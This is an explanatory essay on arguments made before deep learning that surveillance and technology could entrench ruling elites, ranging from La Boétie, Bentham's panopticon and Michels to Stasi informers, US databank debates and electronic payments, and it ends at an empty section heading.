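# Arguments before deep learning that surveillance and technology would entrench elites

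## What rulers need from the people they rule

From the late eighteenth century onward, writers discussed how new technology might help small ruling groups hold on to power. In the 1780s, the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham planned a prison in which one inspector could watch every inmate. In the 1960s, writers worried about government computers. By the 2000s, a few writers on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of some equally permanent disaster) asked whether a dictatorship with good enough surveillance might never end.

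Much of this writing rests on an older observation that a handful of people cannot run a country by their own strength. They need others to inform, fight, work and obey, and those people can refuse. If machines did those jobs, refusal would constrain rulers less.

An elite is a small group that makes binding decisions for a much larger population, whether in a state, a party or a company. Accountability is the ability of others to learn what rulers do, demand reasons, and punish or remove them. Entrenchment is a change that makes a ruling group harder to remove. A group can become stronger for a time without becoming entrenched. Winston Churchill, for example, led Britain to victory in Europe in May 1945 but lost office in July. Surveillance is the systematic collection of information about people to influence or control them. Technocracy is rule by people whose claim to power is technical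 expertise.

The debate changed in about 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a deep neural network. Such a network is a program that learns layers of patterns from examples. Within a few years similar networks were recognising faces and transcribing speech cheaply and on a large scale. Until then a person usually had to watch the footage or listen to the tape, and anyone who wrote about a machine that could watch a whole population was mostly guessing. Those guesses are worth checking because they predate the machines.

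### La Boétie and Hume on obedience

In about 1548 Étienne de La Boétie, a French student of seventeen or so, tried to explain why a million people will serve one man who is no stronger than any of them. His *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* (translated 1942) argues that the tyrant has "no other power than the power they give him". A tyrant has only two eyes and two hands of his own, so he relies on his subjects to spy on the population and beat it. They also grow the crops he takes and raise the children who fill his army. La Boétie concluded that people could bring down a tyrant without violence, simply by no longer giving him these things. Scholars still argue over how far his friend Montaigne shaped the text, according to the notes to another edition, La Boétie's *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*.

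Much of La Boétie's essay explains why people keep obeying. They grow up under tyranny and think it is natural. Rulers also distract them. In one of La Boétie's stories, Cyrus of Persia pacified the rebellious city of Sardis with taverns, brothels and public games, and never needed a garrison. Those who still want freedom stay weak because they do not know of one another. Social scientists now call this a coordination problem. The tyranny would end if a million people refused to obey, but someone who refuses alone may be hanged, and nobody can see who else is ready.

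Rulers also need accomplices, whom La Boétie thought the real secret of domination. Five or six people have the tyrant's ear. Six hundred profit under them and place six thousand more in provincial government and finance, until nearly as many people gain from tyranny as would gain from liberty. These helpers sustain the regime, but they are also best placed to kill the ruler. La Boétie claimed that more Roman emperors were killed by their own archers than were saved by their guards, though he relies on classical anecdotes and never counts the cases. His account matters for later arguments because a technology that replaced the six thousand would change a ruler's position even if the rest of the population had never thought of resisting.

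The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741) that rulers have only opinion to support them, because force is always on the side of the governed. By opinion he meant the belief that government is useful and that the existing one is about as good as any that could easily replace it, together with beliefs about who has a right to power and to property. Fear and the hope of reward could strengthen a government that people already accepted, but could not establish one, because a tyrant's bodily force "can reach but a small way" and people fear a tyrant only if they expect others to obey.

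Two points in Hume's essay leave room for technology to reduce a ruler's need for consent. First, he allowed that a sultan of Egypt or an emperor of Rome might drive harmless subjects like animals, against their inclination, but insisted that such a ruler had to lead the mamelukes or the praetorian guard, the soldiers closest to the throne, by their opinion. The consent a ruler needs may therefore be only that of a fairly small armed minority. Second, his argument about fear depends on the limited physical reach of one person. A weapon that extended that reach without anybody's cooperation would make the limit irrelevant. *The Weakening of Power Through Violence* (Champlin, 2011) recounts the same point from the political theorist Hannah Arendt, who held that only perfectly obedient "robot soldiers" could free governors from their dependence on support.

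### The dependence argument

Gene Sharp, an American theorist of nonviolent resistance, developed La Boétie's insight into a list of the sources of a ruler's power. The list in Sharp's *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* includes authority, the number of people who cooperate, their skills and knowledge, and psychological and ideological factors. A review essay, *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, adds material resources and sanctions. Sharp thought that many groups and institutions hold these sources, and that these groups and institutions restrain a ruler best when they are numerous and spread throughout society.

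For arguments about technology it helps to divide the list by task, since a task is something that a machine might do. Ruling groups have needed:

Rulers need information about who is plotting, who owes tax and what is happening in distant provinces, but informers, clerks and governors can falsify or withhold it. They need armed force, but soldiers and police can desert, change sides or refuse to shoot. They need workers to produce the wealth from which they take their share, and workers can strike. They need officials to carry out orders to collect taxes and arrest people, and officials can delay those orders or quietly drop them. Rulers also need people to believe that they are entitled to rule, or at least that nobody better is available. Finally, they need a successor. La Boétie wrote that even elected rulers scheme to pass power to their children, and that the favourites of one tyrant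 are never safe from the next. A ruler's death gives the inner circle something to fight over and everyone else a chance to challenge them.

Many later arguments take one of these needs and claim that some invention will meet it. They share a form, the dependence argument:

1. Rulers need other people to perform some task.
2. Those people can refuse, or perform it badly, and rulers hold back from acts that would provoke them to.
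3. A technology performs the task without them.
4. Their refusal then costs the rulers little.
5. Unless some other restraint takes over, the rulers can do things that they would not have risked before, and they become harder to remove.

Step 2 is weaker than it looks, because people can be needed without being powerful. The German sociologist Max Weber argued in *Bureaucracy*, a chapter on officials published in the early 1920s after his death, that if being needed were the same as having power, slaves would have ruled wherever the economy ran on slave labour. People whom a ruler needs can restrain that ruler only if they can refuse together and survive doing so. A technology can therefore weaken them without replacing them. Surveillance may replace informers, as in step 3, but it may also help a government find the organisers of a strike while the government still needs the strikers as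 much as before.

Step 3 also has a problem, because machines need people to run them. Weber gives the example of Persia, where telegraph officials had orders to report everything that happened in the provinces directly to the Shah, bypassing the local authorities. The Shah then had to rely on telegraph officials instead of governors for news. This helped him only if the officials found it harder to deceive him than the governors had, which Weber does not discuss. At step 5, a ruler who no longer needs people for one purpose still needs them for others. A ruler with an army of machines, for example, would still need people to bring in the harvest.

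Authors also differ in how much they claim. Some say that technology *could* free rulers from those who restrain them. One workable design or good historical case is enough to support this, and a critic has to show that someone would still be able to refuse. Others say that technology *will* do this, as a general tendency. They also have to show that rulers get the technology before their opponents do, that it helps rulers more than opponents, and that courts, parliaments and voters fail to adapt. A writer can easily move from "could" to "will" without showing any of this. The Persian telegraph is quite good evidence that technology could free rulers, but poor evidence that it will, because the same reform gave everyone in the country the right to complain directly by wire.

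### Oligarchy without new machines

The dependence argument assumes that people who can withhold something their leaders need will use that power to keep them in check. Robert Michels, a German-born sociologist, thought they mostly fail to, even in organisations whose whole purpose is to spread democracy. His main case in *Political Parties* (1911) was the German Social Democratic Party, to which he had belonged.

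*Oligarchy* (1970), a sociology reader's long extract from Michels's earlier work, argues that workers must organise because a worker alone is helpless against an employer. But ten thousand members cannot meet whenever business comes up, or hear one speaker if they do, so they appoint delegates. At first they control the delegates closely. The early leagues of Italian farm workers required a four-fifths majority to elect a chief, opened the accounts to every member, and let the chief negotiate with employers only with written authority signed by every member. Some English unions rotated the job or drew lots for it.

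As the work gets harder, delegates have to know labour law and parliamentary procedure, and people chosen by lot won't. The organisation starts to pay its officials and later to train them. Of the 141 students at the party's Berlin school in 1910–11, 52 already worked for the movement, 49 found posts in it as soon as the course ended, and 40 went back to manual labour. Experience makes the officials hard to replace, and they use this as leverage. In May 1906, 24 of the 27 socialist deputies in the Italian chamber resigned after a disagreement with the rank and file over a general strike, and voters re-elected all but three of them. An office held for a long time comes to seem like its holder's property, and the leaders support one another to keep their positions. In some German towns they took turns nominating one another as delegates to party congresses, often without the members noticing.

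Michels's iron law of oligarchy holds that organizations come to be ruled by a few: "Who says organization, says oligarchy." La Boétie had argued that rulers depend on the people, who can withdraw their support. In Michels's account, the members depend on their leader, who threatens to resign.

The evidence supports Michels's iron law of oligarchy as a tendency rather than a law. Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024), though critical, grants that large parties tend to fall under the control of their professional functionaries. Michels himself attributed some of the German party's discipline to a national taste for authority, which would make that party a poor guide to parties elsewhere. He also accepted that members can replace one leader with another, that education makes them better at controlling leaders, and that democratic revolts keep recurring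 however often they fail. He added that rivalry between parties preserves a freedom of speech in the state that a single party tends to stifle. His iron law is therefore about leadership as a position, and it leaves open whether any particular elite can entrench itself. Part of his argument also rested on the size of halls and the reach of a voice. Broadcasting and computer networks have since removed those limits, but they have not given party members the time to master fiscal policy.

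James Burnham, an American writer, later applied the iron law to all of history. George Orwell replied in *Second Thoughts on James Burnham* that a society of free and equal people may be possible even though none has existed, just as aeroplanes were possible in 1900. Orwell thought machines had changed the question by removing the need for most people to be drudges.

Weber found much the same advantage in government offices that Michels found in party headquarters. The political master, whether a king, a parliament or a people with the right to hold referendums, is an amateur dealing with trained experts. Officials widen the gap by hiding what they know and what they intend. Weber accepted that diplomacy and military planning need some secrecy, but he wrote that officials fanatically defend the "office secret" far outside those fields. They fight a parliament's attempts to gather its own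 facts because a badly informed parliament is a weak one. Such secrecy can prevent accountability from the start, because people must know what rulers do before they can demand reasons for it.

Officials who withhold information from the public are also an obstacle to an autocrat. Frederick the Great's decrees against serfdom in Prussia came to nothing because officials ignored them as a dilettante's passing ideas. Weber thought an absolute monarch was worse off in this respect than a constitutional king, who can at least learn something from public criticism. A ruler who could govern without these officials would remove the obstacle, but the public might still see no more of the government's business than before.

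Weber left open whether the power of officials was growing. Rulers can set one expert against another in councils, and business interests often know more about their own trade than the ministry does. But he thought the bureaucratic apparatus itself was almost impossible to destroy. Officials obey the office and not the person in it, so the apparatus works for anyone who gains control of it, and an occupying army need only replace the people at the top. For this reason, and because the state's apparatus controlled the telegraph, Weber expected coups d'état to replace revolutions, as they had in France. Such an apparatus protects a government much better from its population than from its own generals.

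## How being watched changes behaviour

Bentham thought a well-designed building could do much of the work of informers. The idea came from a factory on Prince Potemkin's estates at Krichev, in what is now Belarus, where, according to The Fortnightly Review, his brother Samuel had tried to apply an "inspection principle" to the workers. In *Panopticon; or the Inspection-House*, a series of letters from Krichev dated 1787, Bentham recommended the principle for prisons, workhouses, factories, madhouses, hospitals and schools.

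### The inspection house

Bentham's panopticon is a ring of cells around a central lodge. Each cell has a window in the outer wall and an open iron grating facing the lodge, so daylight makes the prisoner visible to anyone in the lodge. Side walls stop prisoners from seeing one another. Blinds cover the lodge's windows, and thin partitions inside block any light that would show whether somebody is there. A tin speaking tube runs from each cell to the lodge, partly so that no prisoner can tell when the inspector is busy with another. A building 100 feet across would have 48 cells on each floor. An inspector on one floor of the lodge could watch two floors of cells, or 96 prisoners, and Bentham thought six floors, with 288 prisoners, would not be too high.

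Bentham wrote that ideally someone would watch every prisoner at every moment. Since that is impossible, the next best thing is for each prisoner to always believe that someone is watching and have no way to check, so he has to behave all the time.

Bentham thought prisoners would keep believing they were watched only if someone really did watch them. Otherwise a prisoner would try a small breach, then a larger one, and soon learn "the difference between a loose inspection and a strict one". The inspector should therefore watch each prisoner as much as he can. Bentham also wanted the inspector's whole family to live in the lodge, because people with little else to look at would watch the prisoners without pay.

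In Bentham's panopticon, the walls between cells matter as much as the blinds that hide the inspector. Overpowering a guard takes several people acting together, and Bentham asked how prisoners who had never seen one another could plan it. With these walls, he would deliberately create the coordination problem that La Boétie described.

### When a rare glance is enough

A short calculation shows how one inspector can control so many people. A prisoner who weighs costs against benefits will hold back from a breach if:

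chance of detection × punishment > gain

Suppose one inspector watches 100 cells in random order and gives each 1% of his time. To a prisoner, a moment's rest from work is worth one extra meal. The inspector has a 1 in 100 chance of seeing him rest, so the threat of losing 101 meals is enough to keep him working. With two inspectors, the threat of losing 51 would be enough.

The deterrent works only because the blinds hide where the inspector is looking. If the prisoner could see this, he would rest during the 99% of the time when he was unwatched, and no penalty would deter him. Long breaches are riskier than short ones. If sawing through a bar takes 300 separate moments, each with a 1% chance that the inspector is looking, the prisoner has about a 5% chance of finishing unseen.

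The example assumes that the prisoner roughly knows the odds and takes a small risk of a large loss as seriously as the arithmetic warrants. He must also expect to live long enough to lose 101 meals, unlike a man who expects to hang next week. The inspector must recognise a breach and always punish it. The prisoners must also act separately. If all 100 stop work at once, the inspector will catch some of them but may not have enough guards to punish them. The Panopticon reduces the number of watchers needed, but it still needs people willing to inflict the punishment.

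Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest (2025), in *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship*, built a fuller model in which people differ in how much dissent they want to express and how boldly they will express it. An authority chooses how much dissent to tolerate, how closely to watch and how severely to punish. Greater dissent is easier to notice, so the chance of detection is *v* + (1 − *v*)*a*, where *v* is the level of surveillance and *a* is the amount of dissent, both between 0 and 1.

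Suppose the authority tolerates no dissent and punishes all offenders equally. Suppose also that a person values voicing the strongest possible dissent twice as much as avoiding the punishment. In the model, this person speaks out if their desired dissent is above 0.01 when surveillance is at 1%, above 0.33 when it is at 50%, and above 0.5 when it is total. More surveillance therefore silences mild critics first, while the angriest keep speaking out. If the punishment grows with the offence and surveillance is imperfect, the pattern can reverse, with mild critics taking the small risk and the angriest toning down their dissent.

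In Daymude and colleagues' model, an authority can always silence everyone by tolerating no dissent, seeing everything and threatening a penalty that frightens even the boldest. It then never has to punish anybody. This works only if people believe the threat completely and never act together. The researchers also simulated a moderate authority that adjusts its policy a little at a time. In one run with 100,000 people, it first tolerated more and more dissent because punishing so many was a heavy burden, then gradually tightened the rules as people dissented a little less each time. Populations willing to take punishment early on could deter the authority from tightening the rules that far.

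### Who watches the inspector

A person who can see everyone without being seen could easily abuse the position. Bentham thought he had solved this problem. In his Panopticon, the head keeper can watch the guards as easily as the prisoners, so a guard can no longer mistreat a prisoner in private. A visiting magistrate can see all the cells from the lodge as soon as he arrives, whereas in an ordinary prison he has to open them one by one while the staff tidy up the others. Bentham also wanted the doors open to the public, "the great open committee of the tribunal of the world", and did not mind whether visitors came to see a relative or out of idle curiosity.

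Opening a prison to visitors helps hold the keeper accountable because it denies him the secrecy that Weber's officials defended. Like the prisoners, the keeper is uncertain, since any visitor might notice neglect or cruelty. But visitors cannot dismiss him, so somebody with authority over the prison has to act on what they saw. Bentham also accepted that a prison might sometimes forbid all conversation between visitors and prisoners, in which case visitors would see an orderly cell and hear no complaints.

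Nothing in the design of Bentham's prison forces a ruler to admit the public. In his preface Bentham promised security against abuse to "whoever chooses to have it so", and a ruler may prefer to keep the blinds that hide the inspector but exclude the visitors who would check on him. The American writer David Brin's later proposal of reciprocal transparency, in which the watched also watch the watchers, faces the same difficulty. Bentham never got his prison built, so his letters contain only a prediction about behaviour.

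### Foucault's discipline and Orwell's telescreen

The French philosopher Michel Foucault revived interest in the Panopticon with *Discipline and Punish* (1975). He argued that kings had displayed their power through public torture and execution. From the eighteenth century, armies, schools, factories and hospitals relied more on what he called discipline. They gave people fixed places and timetables, observed them, and compared each person with a norm through tests and reports. Bentham had hoped to sell his building to many of these institutions. Foucault claimed that the method had spread without the building, since a teacher could supervise pupils with just rows of desks and a register.

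Foucault also claimed that people internalise discipline. Those who may be watched at any time begin to apply the rules to themselves, so the system keeps working even when no one is watching. He thought that almost anyone could operate it. His account therefore fits poorly with the claim that surveillance entrenches a particular elite, because discipline helps whoever controls the institution, including people who have only just taken it over.

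Internalisation is a stronger claim than deterrence because it implies that people should keep following the rules even once they know that nobody is watching, when fear of punishment alone would no longer restrain them. In *The System Will Choose Security Over Humanity Every Time*, a 2026 study of people who had been in US prisons, participants described staff who censored their messages in arbitrary and unpredictable ways. One, who compared the censorship to the panopticon, still felt the same fears after release. That fits Foucault's account, but it could also be ordinary deterrence, since released prisoners may have good reason to think that the authorities are still interested in them.

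Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949) applied the idea of the inspector's lodge to the home. Party members live with a telescreen, a two-way television that they cannot switch off. They never know when the Thought Police are watching, so they control even their facial expressions. Because the penalties are enormous, the arithmetic above implies that even rare viewing would be enough to make them behave this way.

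In Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the telescreens are mainly for the Party's own members. Most of the "proles", about 85% of the population, do not have one. Party members do the regime's work and could betray it, like the six thousand officials who serve La Boétie's tyrant, so a ruler who could watch them closely would have less to fear. The most senior members can switch off their own screens for a while.

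### Evidence that people hold back

A chilling effect occurs when people avoid doing something lawful because they fear the consequences of being noticed. Much of the research on it began after June 2013, when newspapers published Edward Snowden's disclosures about American internet surveillance.

Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, tested whether those reports put people off reading about terrorism. He chose 48 English Wikipedia articles, such as "Car bomb" and "Hezbollah", that matched terrorism keywords on a US government list for monitoring social media. People viewed them about 81 million times between January 2012 and August 2014. Penney fitted one trend to the months before the reports and another to the months after, and measured the jump between them.

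Views of the 48 articles dropped immediately by more than 30% in June 2013. Fighting in Gaza had sent huge numbers of readers to the article on Hamas in two of the months, and without that article the drop was just under 25%. Views of the other 47 articles had been rising by about 41,000 a month before June 2013 and fell by about 26,000 a month afterwards.

Views of all English Wikipedia articles fell by 15% in the same month, so the general decline accounts for all but about ten percentage points of the drop. Views of articles on infrastructure, such as "Bridge", barely changed. Views of articles on domestic security, most of them about government agencies, fell by 19%, compared with 26% for the 30 most sensitive terrorism articles. Penney describes the 19% fall as statistically insignificant, although it is marked as significant in his regression table. When he corrects for the tendency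 of each month's figure to resemble the last, the fall shrinks to 7% and is clearly insignificant.

The lasting change in trend is better evidence than the sudden drop, since neither Wikipedia as a whole nor the comparison groups had a significant change in trend. Penney could not tell whether readers had found the same information elsewhere. He also had no evidence that anyone had been punished for reading Wikipedia, so readers were probably acting more from vague unease than from fear of a known penalty. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a smaller fall, of about 5%, in Google searches for sensitive terms.

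Experiments avoid the problem that other events in June 2013 may also have changed behaviour. Festic, Büchi and colleagues (2026), in *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, sent news articles on sensitive topics to 827 Swiss internet users 19 times over six weeks. Each time, they randomly assigned each participant a version that did or did not draw attention to data collection. For example, one version covered abortion bans in American states, and the other covered women deleting period-tracking apps because of the bans.

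After reading the surveillance versions of the articles, participants were less comfortable sharing an opinion online, by 0.17 points on a five-point scale. The odds that they felt comfortable searching for information fell by 13%, and the odds that they felt comfortable disclosing personal information fell by 23%. These effects are small, but the treatment was weak and raised participants' sense of being watched by only 0.04 points on a similar scale. Some of the articles may have worked differently, for instance by making the topic itself seem more dangerous.

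*Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2026) reports a survey experiment in Kazakhstan, where the state had put down mass protests in January 2022, with hundreds of deaths and thousands of arrests. In November 2023, Karpa reminded some of the 5,025 respondents that the government could access information about their online activity. The reminder raised the share who declined to answer sensitive political questions by 3.3 percentage points. It had no effect on a harmless question about long working hours.

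The clearest effect was on the question of whether protest for political change is justified, which 28.6% declined to answer without a reminder and about 32.5% declined to answer with one. The reminder raised refusals by 6.1 points among people who followed foreign media and by 0.9 points among those who did not. Karpa suggests that informed people know better which subjects are dangerous, but notes that the others may already have been holding back as much as they would. An increase of this size makes it harder for a government's opponents to find one another, though it would not save the government by itself.

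### Getting used to it and getting round it

People may also adapt to surveillance, evade it or stop caring, in which case rulers would gain only a temporary advantage. The evidence is mixed. Penney found no recovery in the 14 months after June 2013, but his data stop there. In the Swiss experiment, comfort with sharing opinions rose over the six weeks. People who received more surveillance articles were not reliably less comfortable overall, so the effects did not clearly build up.

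Some people take precautions and carry on. Festic and colleagues list earlier studies which found that use of DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises privacy, rose after the 2013 disclosures, and that Hong Kong's national security law had no direct effect on political expression on Facebook. Opponents of the Hong Kong government feared the law more, but they responded by managing their privacy more carefully and became more politically engaged. But in Kazakhstan, Karpa found that promising respondents encryption did not make them more willing to answer, perhaps because they did not believe the promise.

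Even in schools, one of the places Bentham had in mind, the benefits of watching are uncertain. *Surveillance and Disability in Online Proctored Exams*, a 2025 paper on software that monitors students at home, reports that researchers have not established whether the software prevents cheating better than a placebo. Bentham would not have objected to a placebo, though he expected people to test it.

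People can safely test the limits of surveillance only where small breaches bring mild penalties. An American who reads about car bombs and suffers no consequences learns that the risk was low. A Kazakh who tests whether the police read private messages risks a harsher punishment. Adaptation is therefore likely to weaken surveillance most where penalties are mild, and least under governments that rely on fear.

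### Watching without a tower

Some sociologists think the Panopticon is the wrong picture of modern surveillance. In *The surveillant assemblage*, Haggerty and Ericson (2000) argued that Big Brother and the Panopticon had dominated discussion and missed recent developments. They said that surveillance systems that used to be separate were converging. Together, these systems break a person down into streams of data, such as purchases, journeys and medical records, which they recombine elsewhere into a "data double", a profile that institutions can act on.

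This objection limits what Bentham's mechanism can explain. His prisoners can always see the lodge, but a shopper may never think about the shop's database, and people do not change their behaviour for a watcher they have forgotten. The database can still help a government find opponents it wants to arrest. Unlike frightening people into silence, this use of surveillance works in secret.

People can be unsure whether they are being watched even without a tower. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) quotes Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, which reasoned that people who do not know whether someone is permanently recording their unusual behaviour will try not to attract attention. They worry about what somebody may do with the record years later. The watcher can also be an ordinary person. *Don't Look, But I Know You Do*, a 2026 study of people who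 share chatbot accounts, found that users softened or deleted sensitive questions because others on the account might read them, and that some of the same users looked at what the others had written.

Haggerty and Ericson's account also weakens the argument that more surveillance strengthens a ruling group. The Panopticon lets one inspector see everybody, whereas scattered systems give many organisations a partial view, and some of them hold records on the powerful too. How much this protects people depends on whether the records stay separate, because a government that can order every bank, shop and telephone company to hand over its files can later combine them into a single view of everybody.

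## From informers and card files to databanks and machine listening

Police forces tried to combine scattered records into a single view long before they had computers. Hannah Arendt's *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951) describes one attempt. The Okhrana, the secret police of the last tsars, reportedly kept a large card on each suspect, with the person's name in a red circle at the centre. Smaller red circles stood for political friends, green circles for other acquaintances, and brown circles for friends of friends whom the suspect had never met. Lines showed who knew whom.

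Arendt noticed that only the size of the card limited this method. On a big enough sheet, the police could map the relations of an entire population. She thought totalitarian police dreamed of making such a map, and that it was possible in theory, though hard. Earlier police forces had wanted to know what people thought, which is impossible to find out and led them to torture. The police could map who was close to whom without knowing what anyone thought. The map would also help them remove a person along with everyone who might remember that person.

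Drawing the map was hard mainly because of the labour. In a country of 16 million people who each know 150 others, it would need 1.2 billion lines. A clerk drawing one line a minute for 2,000 hours a year would draw 120,000, so the work would take 10,000 clerks a year. By then many of the lines would be wrong. The clerks could also draw only the connections that somebody had seen and reported.

### The labour of watching

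The revolutionary Victor Serge studied the Okhrana's archives after they fell into his comrades' hands in 1917, and he described the work behind its charts in *What everyone should know about repression*. One chart, two feet by three, showed the connections of Boris Savinkov, a leading Socialist-Revolutionary terrorist. Serge counted 23 comrades in red, 37 other contacts in green and nine relatives in yellow. The chart also recorded 17 acquaintances of one woman Savinkov knew, and he may never have heard of any of them.

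To gather this information, agents followed one person hour after hour and wrote daily reports. In serious cases two agents followed the same person without knowing about each other, so that analysts could compare their reports. Other staff opened letters, copied them and indexed the names. The chief codebreaker, Zybin, linked records by hand, using drawers of lists, such as all the Russian towns with a St Alexander Street. If a letter mentioned a nickname, a street and a medical student, he looked for a town with both that street and a medical faculty, then looked for the nickname in his files.

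Informers reported what these agents could not see. The Okhrana's card file of informers held more than 35,000 names. However, an informer inside a revolutionary party had to do useful work for the party. In 1912 a police inspector was pleased to report that an informer had taken charge of smuggling Bolshevik literature into Russia, but Serge pointed out that Lenin's words still reached their readers. Serge blamed the police's failure to save the monarchy, which fell in 1917, on ignorant clerks and agents who worked only for money. But as a supporter of the revolution, he was inclined to think that no police force could have stopped it.

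### What informers did to East Germany

In the 1980s the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 85,000 regular employees, or 0.5% of the population, and 142,000 unofficial informers, or 0.84%. Together they made up about one person in 75. The informers kept their ordinary jobs and reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues.

These figures come from Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, who studied how the informers affected people after the regime had gone. Simply comparing heavily and lightly watched places would be misleading, because the Stasi may have sent more informers to places where people already distrusted the government. The researchers therefore relied on differences between the Stasi's district offices, which chose their own methods even though Berlin made almost all political decisions. Neighbouring counties on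 opposite sides of a district border could have the same laws but different numbers of informers.

Lichter and colleagues compared such pairs of counties. To exclude local reasons for recruiting informers, they used only the part of each county's informer density that they could predict from the rest of its district. They then followed East Germans in a long-running household survey, classifying them by where they lived in 1989, even if they later moved.

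Informers who actively spied made up 0.38% of the population in the average county, and a typical difference between counties (one standard deviation) was 0.14 percentage points. An increase of that size lowered trust in strangers by about a tenth of a standard deviation, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. It also lowered the share of people who intended to vote by 4.5 percentage points, reduced monthly income by 84 euros, or 5% to 6%, and increased the time people spent unemployed. The journal version, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021), also reports lower trust.

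The design is persuasive because districts had little power over anything except surveillance. Before the war, counties with many informers did not differ detectably from neighbouring counties in turnout, unemployment or several other respects, but that check used only 102 observations and could have missed a moderate difference. The study also measures only surveillance by informers, who betray people who trust them and so give their victims reason to distrust everyone. Telephone tapping might frighten people as much without making them suspicious of their neighbours.

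People who distrust one another find it harder to organise, which helps a government stay in power. Yet East Germany's government collapsed in the autumn of 1989 with its informers still in place. Even a secret police force of this size had to choose where to look. According to Quartz's *Seven Soviet-era tips for running a successful police state*, the Soviet KGB concentrated its informers in places where educated young people gathered, such as colleges and high-tech factories. Mass protests in the Lithuanian city of Kaunas in 1972 still surprised the authorities.

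### The quarrel over databanks

Computers were expected to make filing easier before they could be used to watch people. In 1965 a committee led by the Yale economist Richard Ruggles proposed that the US government bring its statistical records together in one centre. Each agency kept its own tapes in its own format, so a researcher who wanted to compare earnings with schooling had to go from one agency to another. In 1966 a government task force led by the economist Carl Kaysen endorsed the proposed centre, which became known as the National Data Center.

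That summer Cornelius Gallagher, a congressman from New Jersey, held hearings on the plan. Its supporters said the centre would be used to produce statistics, not to examine individuals. Critics replied that a computer could join a person's tax and census records only if both identified that person, so the centre would hold everything needed to compile a dossier on anyone. In 1968 Gallagher's subcommittee recommended postponing work until the government could guarantee privacy, and the government never built the centre.

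Paul Baran, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, which did research mainly for the US military, had told the subcommittee that stopping the National Data Center would not be enough. Agencies and companies were building separate computer files, and telephone lines would soon connect them. The connected files could do the same job as the centre without anyone having decided to build it. A 1971 newspaper article, *Threats to Privacy Computer Data Banks Will Collect and Store Dossiers*, called such links perhaps the greatest menace to privacy. One of its examples was a request that an American airline send information to a government computer about where its passengers travelled and with whom.

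Later events supported Baran. In 1977 the US government began Project Match, which compared welfare rolls with the federal payroll to find employees who were claiming benefits. Officials needed only copies of the two lists to run it.

Two American law professors wrote the best-known books of this period on databanks, the computerised stores of records on large numbers of people. In *Privacy and Freedom* (1967), Alan Westin defined privacy as the claim of people and groups to decide when, how and how much others learn about them. He thought that totalitarian states keep the government's actions secret and expose everyone else, and that a liberal democracy should do the opposite. His comparison explains how databanks could weaken accountability even if officials never abused a file, because a government that learns more about its citizens while they learn no more about it moves a little towards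 the totalitarian pattern.

In *The Assault on Privacy* (1971), Arthur Miller argued that inconvenience had done much to protect privacy. Paper files were thin, scattered and hard to search, and tracing someone who had moved away took an official a lot of work. Miller reported that a new laser recording method might fit twenty pages about every American on a single reel of tape. He also expected officials to trust a file more as it grew, whether or not it was accurate.

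Westin and Miller showed that a protection nobody had designed was disappearing, and both thought law could replace it. Neither showed that databanks would keep a particular group in power.

### Why linked records reveal more

Linking files can help a government find one person in a large population. In a hypothetical region of a million people, someone posts anonymous leaflets in three towns on three different days. On each of those days, 10,000 people, or 1% of the population, buy a ticket to the town concerned. Each list of ticket buyers is almost useless alone, because the police cannot question 10,000 people. But if the journeys are unrelated, only about 100 people will be on both of the first two lists, and about one will be on all three.

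Real journeys are not independent, since salespeople and lorry drivers visit many towns, so more innocent people would remain, but the list would still be short enough for the police to investigate. Nothing in any one ticket office's records is suspicious. The suspects emerge only when someone combines the three lists, so a rule that lets each office keep harmless records does not protect the person who posted the leaflets.

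Removing names from records gives less protection than it seems to. In 2000 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated that date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code could single out 87% of Americans. Philippe Golle put the figure at 63% in 2006. An official could identify many people in a supposedly anonymous file by matching these three facts against a list that includes names, such as an electoral roll. This supports the critics of the National Data Center, because its statistical records could have identified people even without names.

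Roger Clarke, an Australian specialist in information systems, coined the word "dataveillance" for the systematic use of personal data to investigate or monitor people. In *Information Technology and Dataveillance* (1988) he observed that following people physically is expensive, while searching their records is cheap and getting cheaper. A government can therefore search everyone's records to find new suspects, which the Okhrana could not afford to do.

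Clarke, like Baran, thought a government could do this without a central databank. It needed many separate files, a network to connect them, and a consistent way to identify each person, such as a national number. Clarke also warned that a welfare office and an employer may define income differently, so a person who was honest with both can look like a cheat when a computer compares the records. If officials then act on the mismatch, the person has to prove their innocence.

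### A payment system designed for the KGB

Governments still had to get the records. Paul Armer, who had headed RAND's computer science department for ten years, argued in *Computers and People* (September 1975) that people would supply the records without being asked. *Surveillance capitalism and cashless society* (2024) reprints much of his account.

In 1971 a group of experts in computing, communications and surveillance imagined that they were advising the head of the KGB and had to design a system for watching every citizen and visitor in the Soviet Union without being too obtrusive. After two days they had chosen an electronic payment system, which would do the country's accounts and supply the statistics that a planned economy needs. Armer thought it was also the best unobtrusive surveillance system they could imagine.

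When a customer in a bookshop presents a card, the shop's terminal calls the customer's bank, which moves the money at once. The bank then knows what the customer spent and where the customer is. Armer thought the danger depended on how many payments went through such a system, how centralised the data were, and how fast they moved. He did not think keeping cash legal would be enough. If people normally pay by card, anyone who withdraws cash for one private purchase will "stand out like a sore thumb", so cash protects people only while many of them use it.

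Armer feared that banks would be unable to resist a government that asked them to spy on their customers, though he did not expect them to do it on their own initiative. He doubted that laws would prevent such government use. He described a system that needs no informers, because shops and customers create the records for their own convenience.

The two-day exercise shows only what the American experts thought would work. The KGB did not build the system, which would have needed people to interpret the payments. But Armer predicted card payments well, including the terminals in shops and the immediate debit.

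### Machines that listen

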